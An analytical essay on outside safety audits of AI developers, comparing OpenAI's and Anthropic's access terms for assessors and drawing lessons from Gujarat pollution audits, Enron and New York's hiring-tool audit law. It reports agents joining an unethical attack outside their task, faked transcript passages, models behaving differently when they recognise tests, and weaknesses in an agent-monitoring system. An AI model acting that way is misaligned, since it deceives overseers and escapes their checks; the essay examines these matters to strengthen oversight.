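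Transluce has a shorter task. It will judge the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI runs on its models after the main training, and it may speak only to researchers whom OpenAI has approved, Mother Jones reported. Both sides intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when OpenAI would also share information on how test results affect its decisions to release a model. That second stage, which is still only an intention, is the only part of the programme that clearly covers managers' decisions.

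Goodfire looks more like a supplier. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and the main readers of its work will be OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work can still help OpenAI, but the public learns little from it about whether the company is safe.

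None of the four assessors can read the Slack messages OpenAI's staff send one another. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all. Von Arx said interviews help assessors find their blind spots. Slack messages would presumably do the same, and would also show what employees wrote before they knew an outsider would read it. None of the assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

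### What OpenAI replies

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally. Its published protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and "cool off" periods.

The point about standards is partly fair. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. A lack of standards might explain why OpenAI needed time to settle the details, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access and the company then excluded the tools that employees use every day.

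Companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals, which gives OpenAI another reason for caution. The worry is plausible because METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. Cool-off periods and locked-down devices are reasonable safeguards, and they would work as well for Slack as for source code, which OpenAI lists among the material that assessors may receive.

The harshest criticism comes from three former safety researchers whom OpenAI fired, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, described outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access weeks after Altman had promised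 far more. The three are not neutral witnesses, but the terms Apollo published support their complaint about access. The firings may also make the remaining staff more careful about what they tell an assessor, even an approved one.

### Anthropic's terms, on paper and in use

Anthropic announced its own arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic may ask for redactions only in limited areas, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. METR can publicly describe any redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified.

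Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in the access they give assessors to staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. At OpenAI, Apollo has to work from a list of staff. METR also has the same tools as a risk team, which probably give it access to many of the internal messages that OpenAI's assessors cannot see.

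Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the bottom tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which Anthropic likened to the examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks. The comparison is fair for access, but Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

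METR has worked under several sets of terms. On 20 October it published a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers had agreed to do it before the new programme began, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check.

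The next publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was more ambitious and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier, possibly because the work had been going on for months. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose the redactions and include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

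Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. This is a good reason, perhaps better than usual, because publishing a way to speed up AI research would add to the risk METR was assessing. But nobody else can check METR's reasoning, so readers have to take its conclusions largely on trust. Deep access therefore makes an assessor's independence more important.

### METR's proposal and the four assurance levels

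On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR set out how it wanted to work. The assessor would be allowed to disclose whether a company had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR's earlier monitoring pilot at OpenAI would not have met this modest demand.

In its proposal for an alignment assessment, also from October, METR asks for much more. The aim is to work out the worst that a developer's AI agents could plausibly do. An assessor would survey many kinds of misbehaviour across the company's models, study real incidents (METR's example is the Hugging Face attack), and run its own experiments on unreleased models. For those experiments, METR wrote, an assessor should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the simulated environments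 in which the company trains its models.

A broad survey matters because nobody knows in advance where a model will misbehave. If METR examines one training run and finds nothing, there may still be a problem in another. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR's current task is "less expansive" than the proposal.

Brundage and colleagues offer a way to compare such arrangements in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which dates from January 2026. Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

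- Level 1 is an audit of particular systems over a fixed period. The auditor has limited access to non-public information and relies a good deal on what the company says.
- At level 2 the auditor sees more, depends less on the company's word and examines the organisation as well as its systems. The paper treats this as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- Level 3 goes further towards continuous checking and towards catching a company that misleads its auditor.
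- Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even against deliberate deception by the company.

The paper predates both companies' programmes, so the placements below are inferences from its definitions.

| Arrangement | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | 1 at most | Six days, agreed questions, data that OpenAI gathered |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 1 | Tests stated claims with non-public evidence, for a fixed period and with approved staff |
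| METR at OpenAI | 1 | Detailed evidence, but about one training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 1 at most | A short review of the company's own tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | None | Technical help more than a check on the company |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to 2 | Access across the organisation, including its staff and safety practices |

Apollo could reasonably rank a little higher, because testing four stated claims is closer to a true audit than most evaluators have come. The weakness of its arrangement is that OpenAI picks the models, the staff and the period. None of the arrangements comes near level 3, because none is designed to catch a company that deliberately hides something. METR has the best chance of catching this at Anthropic, where an employee can tell METR what is being hidden.

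The levels describe what the auditor can know, but the public may know much less. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the clearest example. It probably comes closest to level 2 of all these arrangements, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence before the public could read it.

### Two limits that better terms would not remove

Too few people can do this work. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, while six researchers with an employee's access receive as many documents as an employee and must also design their own tests. Krell has a stake in the matter because Suzu Labs sells security services, but the point about numbers is hard to dispute.

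METR's publications give some sense of how few evaluators there are. Nikola Jurkovic and Beth Barnes wrote the October review of Anthropic's risk report with one colleague. A month later both were among the eleven contributors to a different kind of study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR is working inside two rival companies, and all six signatories of the White House accord are due to hire an auditor by the end of December. This shortage also makes access harder to negotiate, because a company has more reason to guard its secrets from an evaluator that works with a competitor.

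AI can do some of the reading, and the Hugging Face investigators could not have made progress without it. But they thought a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes their AI reviewers made. Better models may narrow that gap, but an assessor who uses a company's model to judge that company's models still has to question whether the reviews can be trusted.

The other limit is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that developers rely on artificial situations because nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, and that newer models are better at noticing signs that a situation is artificial. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A test can therefore make a model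 look worse than it is in real use, as well as better. But the models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use, so such tests are still useful for comparing models.

A right of access doesn't change how a model reacts to a test, but assessors who can see records from training and internal use learn what the model did when nobody was testing it. Apollo's claim about internal use may therefore prove the most informative of its four. The records can be faked, however, as passages in the Hugging Face transcripts were. A model that learns to alter them well would be much harder to catch than one that merely behaves well during tests.

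### What the outsiders have found

Despite these limits, voluntary access has produced information the public would probably not otherwise have. The investigators at OpenAI found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, although they recognised it was unethical and outside their task. The monitoring pilot uncovered several weaknesses in the system that watches OpenAI's agents. OpenAI reported that it had fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

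These arrangements are also far better than the first ones. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be called an audit. Confidentiality agreements covered all of it, METR had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and the companies had not formally committed to using the results when deciding whether to release the models.

Even the better arrangements affect what evaluators choose to write. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several companies and let them drop out silently. The report stands by its conclusions but acknowledges sometimes leaving out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment, and avoiding language that invited comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but an assessor with a legal right of access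 would have less reason to avoid the comparisons that customers and legislators would most like to have.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the most important result so far. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected so large an effect. The estimate rests partly on internal models that outsiders had never seen, so nobody could have made it from public releases alone. Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic wrote that policy, and no outside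 body can require it to act on Cotra's reading.

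## Pollution audits in Gujarat: a trial of who picks and pays the auditor

METR and Apollo depend on the companies they assess for access, and a commercial auditor would also depend on them for fees. Nobody has run an experiment on how much this distorts AI audits, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran one on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They changed who picked and paid the auditor at some factories and left the old arrangement in place at others. They found that auditors routinely reported false passes for the factories that hired them, and that most of the false passes disappeared when the auditors' incentives changed.

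### The system before the trial

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution, and send a report to the plant and the state regulator. Under the rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. The regulator could close a plant that filed no audit, or cut off its water and electricity.

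Gujarat therefore already had much of what critics want for AI, including compulsory audits, fixed limits and a regulator with real powers, but everyone involved thought the system worked badly. Auditors and plants told the economists that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants that kept the old system during the trial paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator distrusted the reports and hardly looked at them. Industry then went to court to abolish the audits because the regulator wasn't following them up, but lost the case.

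### What the economists changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. Most were textile factories. The economists randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four parts:

- *Assignment.* A random draw decided which auditor went to which plant, and the plant had to accept the result.
- *Payment.* Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
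- *Repeat measurements.* Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to check a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors got $700 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the most accurate half $1,050.

The other 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the same colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors or telling the regulator the results. The economists could then compare the auditors' reports with the measured pollution under both systems.

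### False reports and real pollution

| | Plant hired the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the legal limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of reported passes over true passes, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

("Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.)

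Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, and the repeat measurements did not, as they would have if plants had cleaned up exactly as much as the law required. Auditors also recorded some very clean plants as passing narrowly, possibly because that was cheaper than measuring them properly.

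The new system cut false passes by about 80%, but auditors still reported far more particulate readings just under the limit than the colleges found.

Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010, and these firms reported higher pollution at the plants where they had the new incentives. The improvement therefore did not come from attracting more honest firms, or from paying firms more overall, since extra money would have given them more resources for all their audits.

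The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) In *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the fall at 28%. Nearly all of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group make the average reduction look larger. When the economists capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

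The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions in pollution and many remained over the limit. This fits the way the regulator behaved, since an honest report was most likely to hurt the dirtiest plants. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, more than 70% of its actions were closure notices or power cuts, compared with under 10% for readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

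### What the design cannot separate

Every plant in the new system got all four parts, and the sample was too small to test them separately, so the trial shows that they work in combination but not how much each contributed. Pay for accuracy started a year later than the rest, which provides some weaker evidence of its separate effect. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system had been falling through 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. That suggests the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors at plants under the old system also became more accurate after the colleges had recently checked another of their clients, which hints that the repeat measurements had an effect of their own.

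Duflo and colleagues also think the parts need each other, and a small example shows why. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose an auditor finds a plant over the pollution limit and can either report it or record a pass. The plant pays $1,000 a year and will stay for three years if it is happy, so it is worth $3,000 to the auditor. An honest report has a 60% chance of losing the client, an expected cost of $1,800. A false report has a 2% chance of being discovered, which would cost the auditor $10,000 in lost business, so its expected cost is only $200, and an auditor who cares only about money will file it.

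| Arrangement | Cost of honesty | Cost of lying | Auditor gains by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant picks and pays | $1,800 | $200 | Lying, $1,600 |
| Repeat measurements only: chance of discovery rises to 15% | $1,800 | $1,500 | Lying, $300 |
| Random assignment only: plant can't dismiss the auditor but withholds half the fee after a bad report | $500 | $200 | Lying, $300 |
| Random assignment and payment from a pool | $0 | $200 | Honesty, $200 |
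| The same, with repeat measurements | $0 | $1,500 | Honesty, $1,500 |
| All four: a false report also loses a $400 bonus half the time | $0 | $1,700 | Honesty, $1,700 |

With assignment and pooled payment alone, a plant that fears closure could erase the auditor's incentive to be honest with a $300 bribe. Repeat measurements raise the bribe needed to more than $1,500. The table also leaves out the cost of measuring. If proper readings cost $600 and an auditor can save that by making them up, assignment and pooled payment alone are not enough, because the auditor will collect the fee without visiting the plant.

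The ranking depends on the numbers used. If the chance of discovery were 20% instead of 15%, repeat measurements alone would make honest reporting more profitable than false reporting. The trial did not test the parts of the package separately, so a regulator who adopts only some of them would be guessing at the effect.

Indian governments have since had to make such guesses. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the match, and plants pay a fixed cost. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment and allow the government to bar auditors who falsify data. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still lists audits assigned by the project owner among an auditor's tasks. If owners can use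 that clause to choose their own auditors, the national system will lose random assignment, the part of the Gujarat reform it copied most directly.

### Gatekeepers, and why Andersen kept Enron

Legal scholars call auditors *gatekeepers*, private parties who can stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate, for example by not approving a company's accounts. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher 2026) explains why gatekeepers should in theory be honest even though the client pays them. A gatekeeper with many clients gains little from one client's misconduct and could lose the reputation that brings in the others. In the example above, the risk to the auditor's reputation would be another reason not to lie.

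Langenbucher also describes how this can fail. Outsiders may be unable to tell that a gatekeeper has done a bad job, or one client's fees may grow large enough to outweigh the damage to the gatekeeper's reputation. A firm, or someone inside it, may also find it profitable to be known as accommodating.

Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron are the standard example of the risk in letting a company pick and pay its auditor. Enron, an energy company, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. It had kept billions of dollars of activity off its books to make its finances look better. Andersen knew the accounts were risky and put Enron in its "Maximum" risk category in 1999 and 2000, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). In February 2001, 14 senior partners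 met to decide whether to keep the client. They discussed the conflict of interest created by Enron's finance chief, who was running funds that traded with the company, and decided to stay. The next month, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from overseeing the Enron work at Enron's request.

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for consulting. Andersen had helped design some of the transactions it then audited. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that auditors lose the client if they refuse too often and could go to jail if they agree to everything. He added that it was too early to know whether the fees had swayed Andersen. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, replied to such suspicions that Enron brought in a tiny part of the firm's revenue. That is a fair point about the firm, but the partners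 on the Enron account presumably had much more of their careers depending on it.

By the end of August 2002, after being caught, Andersen had closed its public auditing practice, and its American workforce had shrunk from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000. The risk of such a collapse had not deterred the firm, which suggests that its partners thought discovery unlikely or did not think they were doing anything that would bring it down. John Coffee of Columbia Law School argues in *Understanding Enron* that during the 1990s the expected cost to auditors of going along with a client's misbehaviour fell while the benefits rose.

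Some people dispute how much of this was Andersen's fault. When a committee of Enron's board blamed the firm, an Andersen partner dismissed its report as a "self-review" meant to protect the company's leaders, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). Morrison (2004) argued in *Rush to judgment* that the facts supported neither the case against Andersen nor the regulation that followed. The Senate investigators also blamed the board. They found that Andersen had told the directors on Enron's audit committee in February 1999 that some of the company's accounting would "push limits", and that no director objected or asked for a second opinion. The audit committee's chairman did not remember hearing those words.

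This should worry anyone who relies on the board committees in the White House accord. Enron's committee rarely heard from Andersen outside formal meetings. When a senator asked the committee's former chairman whether an auditor had ever admitted to being too close to management, he replied that such auditors "would not last very long".

### The oversight board that followed

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It put the auditors of listed companies under a new private nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may do such audits, investigates auditors and fines them. The act also restricted the other services an auditor can sell to a client and made executives sign off on their companies' accounts.

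The client still chose and paid the auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left that out. The reform raised the chance of being caught and the penalties, and it reduced the consulting money at stake, but an auditor who delivered bad news could still lose the client. The closest case in the invented example is repeat measurements without assigned auditors or pooled payment, and whether that is enough depends on how much the client is worth to the auditor. The Gujarat trial can't show whether repeat measurements are enough by themselves, because no plant had them without the other changes.

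### Credit ratings before 2008

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how credit rating agencies' dependence on the companies they rated affected their ratings. One found that, within the same agency, the internal team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business. The gap between the teams' judgments also predicted later downgrades. The other compared an agency paid by the rated companies with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business to lose. Neither study was an experiment, but both are consistent with the results of the Gujarat trial.

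Ratings had another problem that pollution audits did not. Langenbucher notes that several laws relied on the agencies' scores, so a company needed a good rating for legal reasons even if nobody trusted it. An agency can therefore keep its customers after its ratings stop being reliable. AI audits could have the same problem if a law rewarded companies for passing them without also requiring checks on the auditors.

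In 2008 New York's attorney general got credit-rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, which weakened the link between the fee and the rating. US and EU law later added supervision and rules on conflicts of interest, and the EU also required some rotation of agencies and made them liable for gross negligence. Under both, the rated company still generally chooses and pays the agency. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

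### What carries over to AI

The biggest difference between these audits and AI audits is that pollution has an agreed measure. The particulate limit in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the engineering colleges used the same procedures as the auditors, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence that something was wrong. No comparable number exists for whether a model would deceive its developers, so two competent assessors could disagree without either being careless or dishonest.

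Paying assessors for accuracy would therefore be a bad idea for most AI audits, because without a true reading to compare against, it would reward them for agreeing with whoever checked them. Repeat measurements could still work for the factual parts of an audit. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests on a saved copy of the same model, check whether the transcripts support the report, or compare the company's claim about computing power with its records. These checks would catch invented or sloppy results, the main problem in Gujarat, but not poor judgment about what to test.

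Even when everyone agrees on a measure, it can fail to detect a harm. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Outsider Oversight* that the US standards agency NIST tested facial recognition systems for years without comparing results across demographic groups. When it made that comparison, it found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

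Auditors in Gujarat booked their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters harder or its boilers lower on the day. An AI model may similarly behave better when it recognises a test. Surprise visits help with this problem at factories, and the closest equivalent for AI is probably to examine records of ordinary use.

Random assignment would be difficult in frontier AI, which has only a handful of assessors, and they specialise in different things. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and more volunteers than the new system needed. Learning how a developer's systems work also takes a long time. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex settings like financial auditing, it may be better to assign an auditor for longer than a year.

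The principle that a company should not be able to choose or dismiss its auditor still applies. A government could appoint the auditor for a fixed period of several years. The six companies that signed the accord could do something similar without a law by paying into a common fund and letting a body they do not control assign the auditors, though they would have to give up the freedom that the accord's defenders like about it.

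METR depends on the companies for access but not for money, so a common fund would not be enough without a right of entry. Under India's 2025 rules, auditors assigned by the government have the power to enter a site, take samples and demand documents.

Reputation may protect AI audits better than it protected Enron's, at least for now, because METR and Apollo have little to sell except their credibility. Duflo and colleagues note that reputation tends to work better in markets with few auditors, but that recent American history shows it isn't reliable without a regulator. Reputation could become a weaker safeguard if many firms start competing for the work.

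Some scholars want to make financial gatekeepers liable for failures even when they were not negligent, but Langenbucher thinks this would be inadequate for AI auditors, partly because the rules they check against are still changing. She proposes instead that auditors be accredited, independent and required to disclose their testing methods and standards.

Even honest audits would have a limited effect without penalties. In the year before the trial, the Gujarat regulator disconnected the utilities of about a tenth of the plants, so owners had reason to fear an accurate report, yet only the worst polluters cut their pollution. The White House accord has no penalties, so better incentives for auditors would probably change the reports more than the companies' conduct.

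## Two laws that already require audits: New York hiring tools and Europe's online platforms

Gujarat's compulsory pollution audits produced little useful information until plants no longer chose their own auditors. New York City and the European Union have since made some software audits compulsory too, and both let the audited company choose its auditor. New York's law covers tools that employers use to screen job applicants, and the EU's covers the largest online platforms and search engines. Neither law was meant for frontier models, but both show how much control a company can keep over an audit that the law requires.

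### What New York requires

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bans the use of an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. These programs score, rank or recommend people for a job or promotion, for example by reading their CVs. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

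The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) makes the employer or employment agency that uses a hiring tool responsible for having it audited. The vendor can commission an audit and share the results with customers, but the law does not stop it from selling an unaudited tool. Early drafts put the duty on vendors. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reports that the duty moved to employers after large employers and vendors lobbied.

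An auditor counts as independent if it had no part in building, selling or using the tool, is not employed by the employer or the vendor, and has no financial interest in either. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as one, since most auditors are commercial firms paid by clients. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

The required test is simple arithmetic. The auditor works out what share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group the tool selected, then divides each group's rate by the rate of the most selected group. The result is the *impact ratio*. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 215 of 412 white men, the highest rate of any group, and 95 of 226 Black men:

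- White men: 215 ÷ 412 = 52.2%
- Black men: 95 ÷ 226 = 42.0%
- Impact ratio for Black men: 42.0 ÷ 52.2 = 0.81

US employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method may disadvantage a group, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. This tool would narrowly pass for Black men. In the same example, it selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Because ratios for such small groups are unreliable, an auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data if it reports the group's numbers and explains the omission.

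Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which can hide a large difference. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, women are reaching interviews at a quarter of the men's rate, and the audit doesn't show it. (These numbers are invented, but employers do set their own cut-offs.)

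Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary on the careers section of its website. The summary includes the date of the audit, where the data came from, each group's numbers and impact ratio, and how many people the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

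The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool daily for a year could in theory owe almost $550,000.

New York City's law does not penalize employers for a bad audit result. According to the city's official guidance, an employer can publish a very low impact ratio and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

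### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test under the department's rules only when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached by other means.

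Under New York City's law, an employer that counts the software's score for 51% of a decision and an interview for 49% needs an audit, while one that counts them equally does not. Nobody outside the company normally sees the weights. The employer doesn't have to register its tools or explain to the city why it thinks a tool is exempt. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes this as "unfettered discretion".

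The rules are stricter than some employers seem to think. In one example from the rules, a tool that only screens CVs at an early stage needs an audit, even though people make the final decision. But one person Groves interviewed called the law's definition of covered tools a huge loophole, since a company can always say that a human "ultimately clicks something". An auditor described clients deciding on similar grounds that the law did not apply to them.

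### Few audits, and what was in them

Soon after the law took effect, researchers at Cornell University and elsewhere searched employers' websites and found 13 separate audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). Groves put the number of published audits at about 20 in March 2024, in a city with roughly 200,000 employers. By September 2024, a public tracker listed 25 companies, two of which had taken their reports down, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

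Most of the 200,000 employers are probably too small to use such software, so the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, are a better comparison. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of them, while an industry report found that over 98% use software to manage applications. This doesn't show that the other 96% or so broke the law, because application software does not always score people, and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

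The Cornell researchers called this problem "null compliance". An employer with no audit on its website might not use a covered tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Auditors told Groves that some employers commissioned an audit and then didn't publish it, so the published audits probably show better results than the unpublished ones.

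Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which took six people hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations. These reports contained 116 audits, because many covered several tools or jobs. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, so the team is not neutral on the subject, but it published its data and code.

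Just over half of the audits (53%) had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, although the Cornell researchers had found 96% of individual ratios above 0.8. Both figures can be true because a full audit can include more than 20 ratios, so a few low ones can be spread across many audits. No ratio that compared only men and women fell below 0.8.

The data behind the ratios was often poor. About 16% of the reports used test data, which the law allows when an employer has too few real applicants. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results would not measure anything about the tool. In another case, every group in the test data had the same selection rate. Employers can also pool their records, so a company may post an audit that contains little or no data about its own hiring.

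In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the impact ratios by assuming that every unknown applicant belonged to the same group. In the city's example above, the tool also assessed 250 people of unknown race or sex. If they were all Black men and the tool rejected every one, the impact ratio for Black men would drop from 0.81 to 0.38. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.39.

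The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. Under it, 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure would be 28%. Even at 28%, it is hard to be confident that a published ratio of 0.85 reflects a true ratio of at least 0.8.

Some companies nevertheless presented their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening was free of "any biases", but the public version of the audit did not report the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass", and the researchers found no case in which it gave a "fail".

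### What auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 or 17 auditors and other experts (the report gives both numbers) for an Ada Lovelace Institute study that ran from June 2023 to January 2024. The group is small and drawn largely from firms that sell audits, so the interviews are better evidence of how audits are done than of how they affect applicants.

The auditors' biggest difficulty was getting data. Many employers do not record applicants' race or sex, and vendors sometimes hold the hiring records and are reluctant to share them. One client without data on sex told its auditor to assume that half the applicants were women. Some auditors guessed race and sex from people's names, which the city forbids. The rules contributed to these problems. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the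 tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Publishing poor audit results could also invite a lawsuit. "Everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight," said a person with experience at a vendor. The law's sponsors wanted openness to curb unfair hiring, but the requirement to publish also gave employers with poor results a reason to say nothing. Other employers waited to see whether the city would fine anyone.

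The auditors interviewed did like having one standard calculation, and some said the law had led clients to adopt better AI and data practices. One interviewee compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly. Groves still concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer.

### The Comptroller's review

Applicants could in principle enforce the law by complaining, but they rarely know why they were rejected or whether software was involved. In September 2024 the department told Columbia News Service that it had received no complaints.

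The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published its findings in December 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* how the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

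The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed. They found at least 17 potential problems where the department had found one, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. The city's technology office could have helped with such checks, but the department hardly used it.

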